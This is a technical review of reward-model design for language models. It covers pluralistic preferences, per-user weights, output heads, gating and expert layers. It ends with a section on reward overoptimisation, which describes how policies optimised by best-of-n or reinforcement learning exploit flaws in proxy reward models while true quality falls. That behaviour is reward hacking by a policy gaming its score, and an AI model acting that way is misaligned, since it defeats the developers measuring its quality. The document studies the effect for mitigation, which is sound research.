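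But some cycles may come from a mixture of rankings that are each consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows how a language model that switches between several rankings can appear to have cyclic preferences, and uses a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to recover the separate rankings.

Cycles in human preferences for language-model responses are harder to measure because the usual ways of collecting data hide them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses and *WorldPM* used net vote counts, and neither format can contain a cycle. Separate comparisons by different people can contain cycles, but random errors can also produce them. If labellers agree with each other 73% of the time, and all their disagreements are random errors spread evenly over the pairs, about 13.5% of sets of three responses will look cyclic without any real cycle. Finding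 real cycles would require many judgements of the same three pairs.

*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that cycles are widespread in real comparison data outside language models, including contests between players. However, one player can beat another because of how their styles match up, which has no clear equivalent when a person compares two answers. Cycles are therefore a weak reason so far to give up single scores, and disagreement between people is much better documented.

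### What one score learns when people disagree

Suppose 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits the population perfectly with a score difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. But it predicts that each person will choose A 60% of the time, although nobody does. The score difference would be the same if everyone did choose A 60% of the time.

A pooled model can be at most 60% accurate here, while a model given each person's identity could reach 100%. The same limit applies to the policy. If it always answers A, it gives 60% of people the answer they prefer. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the figure falls to 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument with a 51/49 split.

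With more than two responses, a pooled model may not even follow the majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a labeller's income or the instructions they received. The paper proves that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and allows any scoring function.

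For example, suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Comparisons | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | beats B 60% of the time and C 60% | 60% |
| B | beats A 40% of the time and C 100% | 70% |
| C | beats A 40% of the time and B 0% | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the pooled model ranks B highest. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C in the data, the model would have ranked A first. The 60% of labellers who prefer A to B could also get A ranked first by falsely ranking B last.

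A pooled model also doesn't capture how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% each gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 units, but a reward model trained on users' choices favors leaving the information out because 80% prefer that. The team proves that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

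### How many numbers does each person need?

One solution is to give each person their own scores. Training a separate reward model for everyone would take far too many comparisons, so Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that people's tastes are different blends of a few shared ones. Their model learns B basis reward functions, R₁ to R_B, and gives person i a list of B weights that add up to 1:

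rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y).

Two basis functions are enough for the 60/40 example. Let R₁ score A 3 points above B, and R₂ score B 3 points above A. Someone with weights (1, 0) then chooses A 95% of the time, someone with (0, 1) chooses B 95% of the time, and someone with (0.5, 0.5) is indifferent.

Bose and colleagues use a low-rank factorisation. They treat people's scores as a table with a row for each person and a column for every possible response, and model it as the product of a narrow table of personal weights and a short table of basis scores. The number of basis functions, B, is the rank. They can't store a column for every possible response, so they compute the basis scores with a linear layer on the 4,096-number hidden state of a frozen reward model. With 10 basis functions and 643 people, that means training about 47,000 numbers. For a new person, they freeze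 the basis functions and fit only the weights.

Bose and colleagues tried ranks from 2 to 50 and chose between them by cross-validation, which compares settings on data held back from training. They tested the method on three datasets:

- PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, scored by ten reward models. The team simulated 2,000 users as different blends of those ten models.
- Reddit TLDR contains comparisons of summaries. The team used 40 human labellers, half of them for training.
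- PRISM contains feedback on conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. After filtering, the team had 643 people for training and 643 for testing.

The table gives accuracy on new users, compared with a pooled Bradley–Terry model trained on the same hidden states.

| Dataset | Comparisons from each new user | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
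| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TLDR, 100 comparisons per training user | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM is the weakest test of the idea because its users are constructed as blends of ten reward models, so ten basis functions are enough to represent them. The other datasets use real people. On Reddit TLDR, LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when both methods had more training data, so part of the lead came from learning faster. On PRISM the gain is large, but four two-way choices can distinguish at most 16 types of user, so the weights can only roughly capture a new person's preferences.

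Describing each person with more numbers did not help. Variational preference learning, an earlier method that uses 512 numbers per user, reached 58.2% on new PRISM users, below the pooled model.

Barreto and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same design, with what they call reward features in place of basis functions. They tested it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 traits of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. Thirteen numbers can represent any of these users exactly, but the model had to learn the traits from the comparisons. With 32 or more learned features, its accuracy hardly fell as users became more varied. It adapted well to a new user with 30 comparisons, and with only 10 its accuracy was about 70%.

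Barreto and colleagues also tried refitting the final layer of a pooled reward model for each new user, but this was no better than not adapting it. They conclude that the pooled model's features don't capture the differences between users. But the refitting may also have failed because it had to set every weight in that layer from ten comparisons. LoRe worked using the frozen hidden states of an ordinary reward model, which suggests that pooled training doesn't always erase the relevant information.

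Learning the shared features takes many people as well as many comparisons. In a bound that Barreto and colleagues prove, the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and on the whole population shrinks roughly in proportion to

√((W / n + V) / m),

where m is the number of labellers, n is the number of comparisons from each, W is how much the loss varies within one person's comparisons, and V is how much it varies between people. Collecting more comparisons from the same labellers reduces only W / n. With 10,000 comparisons to collect, 100 labellers leave V divided by 100, while 10,000 labellers leave it divided by 10,000. However, fitting individual weights takes several comparisons from each person, so spreading them that thinly would defeat the purpose.

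A model can include several assumed types of people even when nobody has recorded who made each choice. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) averages the predictions of several Bradley–Terry models, with weights that can depend on the prompt or the user. Such a mixture can also represent a Condorcet cycle by giving each type of person its own consistent set of scores.

### When is an average enough?

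A developer may want an average because a chatbot that behaves the same way for everyone has to compromise between its users. Developers also may not want its answers to dangerous requests to depend on personal taste. Barreto and colleagues show that a pooled model also needs less data if people mostly agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks responses by their average value when hidden differences affect all responses in the same random way. They also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count tends to limit the influence of those preferences.

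However, the average a pooled model learns depends on who the labellers are and which responses they compare, as the three-response example shows. A developer who wants a particular compromise can't assume the usual training will produce it.

A middle course is to keep one reward model for everyone but have it report disagreement. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a range of possible values instead of a single score. One version has two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

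P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The means still put all responses in one order, but a large σ marks a response whose value depends on something hidden.

The team tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They measured the share of the variation in value that the response's text explained. In the two-output version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower share revealed the conflict between the two criteria, even though the combined data had no labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison.

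They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did so 13.4% of the time when it scored each response by the low end of its range, but 32.1% of the time when it used the average, so the improvement came from using the low end. With low-end scoring, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

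## At a fixed size, how much do the output head and gating change?

A new output head or a gate can raise a reward model's accuracy by several points while adding less than 0.1% to its parameter count. But most of these designs also use new labels or a different training method, and in the closest comparisons the extra parameters themselves make little difference.

### Linear and multilayer heads

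Unlike the usual linear head, a two-layer head first computes some intermediate numbers from the hidden state h and then combines them:

r = w · a(Wh + b) + c,

where W is a matrix, b and c are constants, and a is an activation function applied to each intermediate number. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with 0, and SiLU is a smooth function of similar shape. The activation function is essential. Without it, the second layer only takes a weighted sum of weighted sums, which a single layer could do.

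The second layer makes the head much larger but barely changes the size of the model. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter backbone with hidden states of 2,560 numbers and a two-layer head with 1,024 intermediate numbers. A linear head on that backbone would need about 2,560 weights. The two-layer head needs about 2.6 million, which is still less than 0.1% of the model.

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared output heads on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a backbone that reads both images and text. They trained on about 200,000 preference pairs and tested on two multimodal benchmarks.

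| Layers in the head | Activation | VL-Reward Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| 2 | none | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1% | 88.2% |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5% | 88.8% |

The two-layer head with SiLU scored highest on both benchmarks. The team reports that the linear head scored lowest, but this is true only on the second benchmark. On the first, the four-layer head scored 2 points lower than the linear head.

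Capacity doesn't explain this pattern well. The first two heads in the table can represent exactly the same functions, yet their accuracy on the second benchmark differs by 2.9 points. Deeper heads can closely approximate shallower ones, so the drop from two layers to four must come from training or chance. The second benchmark also seems small. Nearly all its scores are multiples of 1/170, so the best head's lead over the linear one is probably about ten pairs. The 5.3-point lead on the first benchmark is better evidence that the two-layer head helped in this set-up.

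The benefit was much smaller in *You Only Judge Once*, which also used a multimodal backbone but scored several responses in one pass. Averaged over six benchmarks, a two-layer head with SiLU scored 64.8% and a linear head scored 64.0%. Tanh, the second-best activation in *BaseReward*, scored lowest here at 60.5%.

For text alone, the best evidence comes from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). They compared a linear head with a two-layer ReLU head that had 1,024 hidden units. They trained each head with two backbones, two amounts of data and two versions of an extra text-generation loss (explained below). The table gives average scores on RewardBench.

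| Backbone | Comparisons | Text loss uses | Linear head | Two-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 400,000 | chosen responses | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 400,000 | both responses | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 400,000 | chosen responses | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 400,000 | both responses | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 40,000 | chosen responses | 69.5 | 66.8 |
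| Gemma, 2 billion | 40,000 | both responses | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 40,000 | chosen responses | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 40,000 | both responses | 77.8 | 78.6 |

Across all eight comparisons, the linear head leads in four, trails in three and ties in one, and both heads average 73.4. Yang and colleagues conclude that the linear head is better overall, but they base this on the larger dataset. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they gave the text loss a tenth of the weight in the linear version. Still, these results give no sign that a text reward model needs the extra layer.

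This is what one would expect if the backbone is trained too, since its dozens of nonlinear layers can do the work of one more. A larger head also can't easily make up for a frozen backbone. Yang and colleagues froze the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and trained only a nonlinear head on it. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 62.2% with 8,000 comparisons and 63.8% with 400,000. When they trained the backbone with an ordinary linear head, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 72.1% over the same range.

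Head design may matter more when the backbone is frozen. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask good questions about research, scored questions with a frozen 20-billion-parameter language model. A head of small Transformer layers applied to the last 50 tokens' hidden states did better than an ordinary multilayer head. The Transformer head took up 300 megabytes, enough for about 150 million parameters at two bytes each, which makes it far larger than the other heads described here.

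The inputs to an output head can matter more than its number of layers. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) built reward models on image generators and found that three different head designs all worked reasonably well. Using features from 20 of the generator's layers instead of 8 raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 72.8%. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave text reward models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. On Anthropic's comparisons, ten text-only models all scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the extra inputs, the best model reached 0.84. The toxicity score adds a judgement from outside the network, though the network could in principle have computed the length itself.

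A multilayer head also makes scores harder to interpret. *reward-lens* splits a score into contributions along the linear head's one direction, but according to its documentation, this method doesn't work for truly nonlinear heads.

### Heads with several outputs

An attribute head returns separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Each output usually has its own list of weights, so output k is w_k · h. To rank responses, developers then need to reduce these outputs to one number. If they use fixed weights v_k, the result is

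v₁(w₁ · h) + v₂(w₂ · h) + … = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …) · h.

The bracket on the right is another list of weights, so an attribute head with fixed weights can't represent any ranking that a single linear output couldn't. It can only help by changing what the backbone and the head learn.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared regression and Bradley–Terry reward models by collecting ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses. Annotators rated each response on five attributes, then chose the better one and marked whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After the team discarded the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, 7,118 remained. All the models used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the backbone. The regression models learned to predict the ratings by minimising squared error, while the Bradley–Terry models learned from the preferences.

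| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| The same, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7% |

Predicting five attributes worked slightly less well than predicting helpfulness alone. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss came last, but it was the only method in the table that ignored how much better the chosen response was. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference closed most of the gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best versions of each approach perform about equally well. Their best results came from using both kinds of label, and a final adjustment to the last model's weights brought its score to 94.1%.

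Ratings and preferences carry different information. In 45.5% of response pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. This difference can explain the gain from combining the two sources without any change in capacity, since the final model has the same single linear output as an ordinary reward model.

The training target can matter in other ways too. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models trained as classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on two datasets.

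A distributional head predicts how likely each possible rating is, as the *IntelliAsk* heads do for each quality they judge. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4, and one response is certain to get a 2 while another has an even chance of getting 0 or 4. A head trained to predict the average would score both at 2, but a head with five outputs can distinguish them. This helps developers spot disagreement or avoid risky responses, as do the means and standard deviations in distributional preference learning. But the two responses still tie if developers rank them by average rating.

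Some comparisons of heads mostly reflect how the models were trained. *Pragma-VL* (2026) trained multimodal policies against three reward models: one with a single two-layer head, one that learned separate attributes and then how to combine them, and one with parallel heads. The parallel version did best, and the single-head version left the policy far worse than before training. Many developers have trained good policies with a single head, so the single-head result looks more like a failed training run than a limit on what one head can represent.

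### Keeping the language-modelling head

The reward head that replaces the language-modelling head usually starts with random weights. Early in training, these can push the backbone's hidden states in unhelpful directions and damage what it learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss is meant to prevent this. They keep both heads on the same hidden states and minimise

(1 − α) · reward loss + α · text loss.

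In the simplest version, the text loss trains the model to give a high probability to the responses people chose. The weight α is only 0.01 with the two-layer reward head and 0.001 with the linear one.

The method needs no extra comparisons, and the finished reward model is no larger because developers don't need the language-modelling head to score responses after training. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral with a linear reward head, the text loss raised the RewardBench score from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 comparisons and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000. Averaging three separately trained reward models gave only 69.3 on the smaller dataset.

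The improvement was largest on data unlike the training set. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with a two-layer head, trained on 400,000 comparisons, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on held-out pairs from the same source and from 73.4% to 79.8% on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues also trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a larger dataset. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an earlier reward model with the same backbone and training data.

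Changing the loss without changing the scoring network raised the score by 10 points, so a reward model can perform well below what its capacity allows. Researchers comparing two heads can therefore easily mistake better training for a better design.

### How a gate combines attribute scores

Fixed weights are the same for every prompt, although people may care more about safety when a question is dangerous and more about correctness when it is a maths problem. A gate calculates the weights from the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a gate in ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. ArmoRM scores a response in five steps.

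1. The backbone reads the prompt and the response, and a linear layer turns the final hidden state into 19 attribute scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
2. A small network reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and returns 19 numbers, one for each attribute. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units.
3. The softmax function turns those numbers into weights. It raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1.
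4. Each attribute score loses a multiple of the verbosity score.
5. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected attribute scores.

Suppose there are only two attributes, and response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If helpfulness has weight w and safety 1 − w, the totals are

- A: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- B: 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w

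A wins when w is above 0.6, and B wins when it is below. If two pairs of responses have these same scores, but people want A on a maths prompt and B on a risky one, no fixed w can give both results. A gate can give both by changing w with the prompt.

| Prompt | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Risky | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

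To produce the weights for the maths prompt, the gate's output for helpfulness has to be about 2.2 higher than its output for safety, because e^2.2 is about 9.

The verbosity correction is needed because most of the attribute scores tend to rise with length, and the gate can't subtract anything when all its weights are positive. The corrected score for attribute i is

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · (verbosity score),

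where the team chose each λᵢ so that the corrected scores had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. For example, take a long response with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity, and a short one with 0.7 and 0.3. If λ is 0.4, the corrected helpfulness scores are 0.44 and 0.58, so the short response moves ahead.

The new parts are small. At a hidden width of 4,096, the attribute layer has about 78,000 weights and the gate has about 6.3 million, or 0.08% of the model. The team kept the backbone frozen, fitted the attribute layer to ratings with ordinary linear regression, and then trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

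ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the Bradley–Terry reward model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. The gains were in reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), difficult conversation questions (65.1 to 76.8) and safety (87.8 to 92.2). ArmoRM nearly matched a reward model with 340 billion parameters, which scored 89.3.

Wang and colleagues credit both the attribute scores and the gate for this improvement. But their comparison doesn't include the attribute scores without the gate, so it can't separate the two effects. ArmoRM's training data (eight datasets of ratings and ten of preferences) and its verbosity correction may also have contributed. The result does show that the old reward model's hidden states contained more useful information than its head used, because the backbone never changed.

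### Fixed weights from entropy

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the comparison missing from ArmoRM, though only for safety. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with one output per rule and tried several ways of combining the outputs.

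Their own method uses fixed weights based on entropy, which measures how evenly a rule's ratings are spread over the possible values. A rule that nearly always gives one of two ratings has low entropy, while one that uses every rating equally often has the highest possible. Across the ten rules, those with higher entropy predicted people's choices less well, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy on the combined data. So ENCORE gives rule k a weight proportional to

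e^(−H_k / 2),

where H_k is its entropy. If there were two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 2.5, they would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests. All the models started from the same Skywork reward model.

| How the model scores responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One output, Bradley–Terry | 82.7% |
| Ten outputs, one rule picked at random | 76.4% |
| Ten outputs, random weights | 84.2% |
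| Ten outputs, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten outputs, trained gate | 86.0% |
| Ten outputs, entropy-based weights | 88.5% |

The gate was the three-layer design from ArmoRM, and it beat equal weights by half a percentage point, or about four of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs. ENCORE beat the gate by about 18 pairs. All of that lead comes from one of the five safety tests, which uses prompts that a chatbot shouldn't answer. ENCORE scored 91.9% on that test and the gate scored 77.2%.

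This experiment tests gating only on safety prompts, where the best weights may not vary much from one prompt to the next. A gate might help more on a mixture of maths, conversation and dangerous requests. But the best result here came from fixed weights, and if each output is linear in the hidden state, as in ArmoRM, a single linear head could represent the same scores exactly. Most of the improvement over one output probably comes from training on the 70-billion-parameter model's ratings, which included ten judgements of each response.

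Entropy is also an unreliable guide in principle. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy, so ENCORE would give it the largest weight even though it can't distinguish any two responses. A rule could also spread its ratings evenly and still rank every response correctly. Li and colleagues prove that training gives almost no weight to a rule that rates good responses no higher than bad ones, but high entropy is only a sign that a rule is uninformative in this way. ENCORE also worked on a second backbone, however, where it scored 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights.

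### Expert layers

A mixture of experts applies the same idea inside the network, with a gate that combines larger sub-networks instead of finished scores.

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, built a reward model with two levels of experts from Qwen-1.8B-Chat, using mostly Chinese conversations. At the first level, a small frozen classifier sends each prompt to one of five reward models, for tasks such as roleplay and text creation. At the second, each of those models has five or six LoRA corrections, each specialising in one quality, such as empathy or richness of content for roleplay. A small two-layer network combines the experts' outputs into one score.

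Quan divided the model by task because the tasks seemed to interfere with each other. A reward model trained only on roleplay got 56.7% of roleplay pairs right, but one trained on roleplay, casual chat and text creation together got 52.0%. Training on all three also lowered accuracy on the other two tasks. These figures are all close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence, but they agree with Pan's finding that small specialist reward models beat a small generalist.

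Accuracy on roleplay rose from 56% after the first stage of training to 68% for the finished model. Much of that gain may come from new information. To train the experts, Quan had Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, label which response was better on each quality, at a total cost of about $3,000. The single reward model and the ensembles in the comparison didn't have those labels. The finished roleplay model had also trained on the 40% of human comparisons that Quan held back from the first stage. Training one task's experts took about eight times as long as training an ordinary reward model of the same size.

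The labels could plausibly have helped without any experts. Quan found that human annotators agreed 5 percentage points more often when they judged the separate qualities before giving an overall preference. A fairer test of the design would train a single 1.8-billion-parameter model on the same labels, with one output for each quality.

Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, come closer to a comparison at fixed size. They begin with an ordinary language model and make eight copies of each feed-forward layer, the part of a Transformer layer that processes each token separately. One copy, the shared expert, is active for every token. A gate picks some of the other seven for each token, and the layer's output is

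α · (shared expert's output) + (1 − α) · (weighted average of the chosen experts' outputs).

After training, Fu and Xue merge the eight experts into one feed-forward layer of the original size by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The shared expert's coefficient is α, and each other expert's is its typical gate weight. Because the layers are nonlinear, averaging their parameters isn't the same as averaging their outputs, so the merged model only approximates the larger one.

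The table gives accuracy for reward models built on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The expert versions use six experts for each token in addition to the shared one.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | WebGPT comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2% | 44.6% | 52.2% |
| Experts, before merging | 57.4% | 56.2% | 60.2% |
| Experts, after merging | 58.4% | 57.6% | 60.8% |

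The merged model has the same architecture as the ordinary one, so the two can represent the same functions. The merged model still scored 7 to 13 points higher and did no worse than the version with several times as many parameters. On these figures, the experts helped during training, but their extra capacity wasn't needed afterwards.

However, the baseline is suspiciously weak. The ordinary TinyLlama model did worse than guessing on helpfulness. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the backbone, the ordinary model got only 38.6% of 500 harmlessness pairs right, which is too far below 50% to be chance. It had evidently learned something that favored the wrong responses, and the merged version raised accuracy only to 50.8%. Better training of the ordinary models might have produced much of the same gain.

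Feed-forward layers account for about 0.76 billion of TinyLlama's 1.1 billion parameters, so seven extra copies of these layers add about 5.3 billion.

| Design | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Other advantages over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMoERM | about 9 billion | about 1.8 billion, run five or six times | extra labels, longer training |
| UMM-RM before merging | about 6.4 billion | about 5.7 billion | more computation in training |
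| UMM-RM after merging | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion | more computation in training |

Only the last row fairly compares models of the same size at scoring time, and even those two were trained with different amounts of compute. DMoERM has 1.8 billion active parameters, but a developer has to store five times as many and run the network once for each quality.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated robots' movements using four expert heads and a gate that takes the whole movement as input. It offers a cleaner control for the number of experts, because with one expert the design becomes an earlier reward model, PrefMMT. The four-expert version had the highest average score in all three groups of tasks, though it didn't score highest on every task. All four experts run on every input, so this isn't a fixed-size comparison either. Yuan and colleagues wanted the experts to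 capture different annotators' standards, but the gate receives only the robot's movement, so it can't distinguish between two annotators who disagree about the same movement.

### Does gating add capacity?

Gating adds capacity when the backbone is frozen and its hidden states don't already combine the relevant facts. Suppose a hidden state contains a response's helpfulness h, its safety s, and a number p that is 1 for a maths prompt and 0 for a risky one. A linear head computes

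a·h + b·s + c·p.

Responses to the same prompt have the same p, so the last term cancels when the model compares them. With the scores from the earlier example, A's reward minus B's is 0.4a − 0.6b on both prompts. The linear head must therefore rank the same response higher on both, even though its input includes the type of prompt. A gate avoids this by multiplying the attribute scores by weights that depend on p.

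However, a backbone that can still be trained can do this multiplication itself. It needs only two hidden units with the ReLU function:

- m₁ = max(0, h + p − 1)
- m₂ = max(0, s + p − 1)

If h and s are between 0 and 1, these units equal h and s on the maths prompt and 0 on the risky one. A linear head can then compute

0.2h + 0.8s + 0.7m₁ − 0.7m₂,

which is 0.9h + 0.1s on the maths prompt and 0.2h + 0.8s on the risky one. These are exactly the scores that the gate produced. A modern backbone has thousands of hidden units in every layer, so it has ample room for combinations like this one.

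For an 8-billion-parameter model with a trainable backbone, a gate like ArmoRM's probably adds almost nothing to the range of preferences the model can represent. The gate also doesn't remove the limits of a single score, which vector outputs and per-user weights address directly.

A gate may still make a useful function easier to learn. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) isolates the effect of a gate, though in a language model learning mathematics rather than a reward model. It added an expert that was active for every token. The average score on seven tests was 59.4 without this expert and 59.3 when the expert's output had a fixed weight of 1. When a gate set the weight for each token, the average rose to 63.4. Both versions had the same extra expert, so in this experiment its parameters helped only when the network could adjust their influence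 for each token.

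## How large must a reward model be when a policy is optimised against it?

A reward model that does well on a fixed test can still be too small to train a policy. Optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses, which include those the reward model overrates most. In the experiments so far, larger reward models generally allowed more optimisation before the real quality of the responses fell. But there is no single minimum size, because the size needed also depends on how far a developer optimises, how many comparisons they have and which policy they train.

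### Why a fixed test is not enough

Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every sound response. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed response, so the flaw can lower accuracy on a test of such pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-n picks a flawed response whenever its sample contains one.

| n | Chance that best-of-n picks a flawed response |
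|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Reinforcement learning can go further and make the flawed responses common. A policy that writes only flawed responses, in their original proportions to one another, has a KL divergence of just log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy.

Accuracy also falls because the policy starts to write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts, using a proxy reward model of the same size and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. During training, they checked how often the two reward models ranked the policy's current responses the same way. With ordinary reinforcement learning, agreement fell towards 50%, or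 chance, while the proxy score kept rising. A test set collected before training would not have shown this drop. They also report that smaller proxies became inaccurate faster.

### How the peak moves with size

In their 2022 experiments with gold and proxy reward models, Gao and colleagues optimised the same 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a confused answer about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Best-of-30,000 then chose an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold score on a single question can fall and then rise. Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed a pattern regular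 enough to fit with a formula.

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the average gain in gold score over the starting policy, then

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results well for samples of up to 60,000.

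To find the best-of-n peak, write the gain as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α / 2β.

Putting this back into the formula gives a maximum gain of α²/2β − α²/4β, or

α² / 4β.

If α stays the same, halving β therefore doubles the maximum gain and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs.

The table shows gains for two hypothetical proxies, in standard deviations of the gold score. Both have α = 0.8, but β is 0.25 for the smaller proxy and 0.16 for the larger.

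| n | KL in nats | Gain with the smaller proxy | Gain with the larger proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 34 | 2.56 | 0.64 (peak) | 0.87 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 0.44 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A developer who picks the best of only four responses would gain little from using the larger proxy. At n = 1,400, the larger proxy's gain is more than twice the smaller one's, and at n = 60,000, the smaller proxy has lost nearly all its benefit. In the real best-of-n experiments, α also changed with size, so the effect of size was less simple than in this example.

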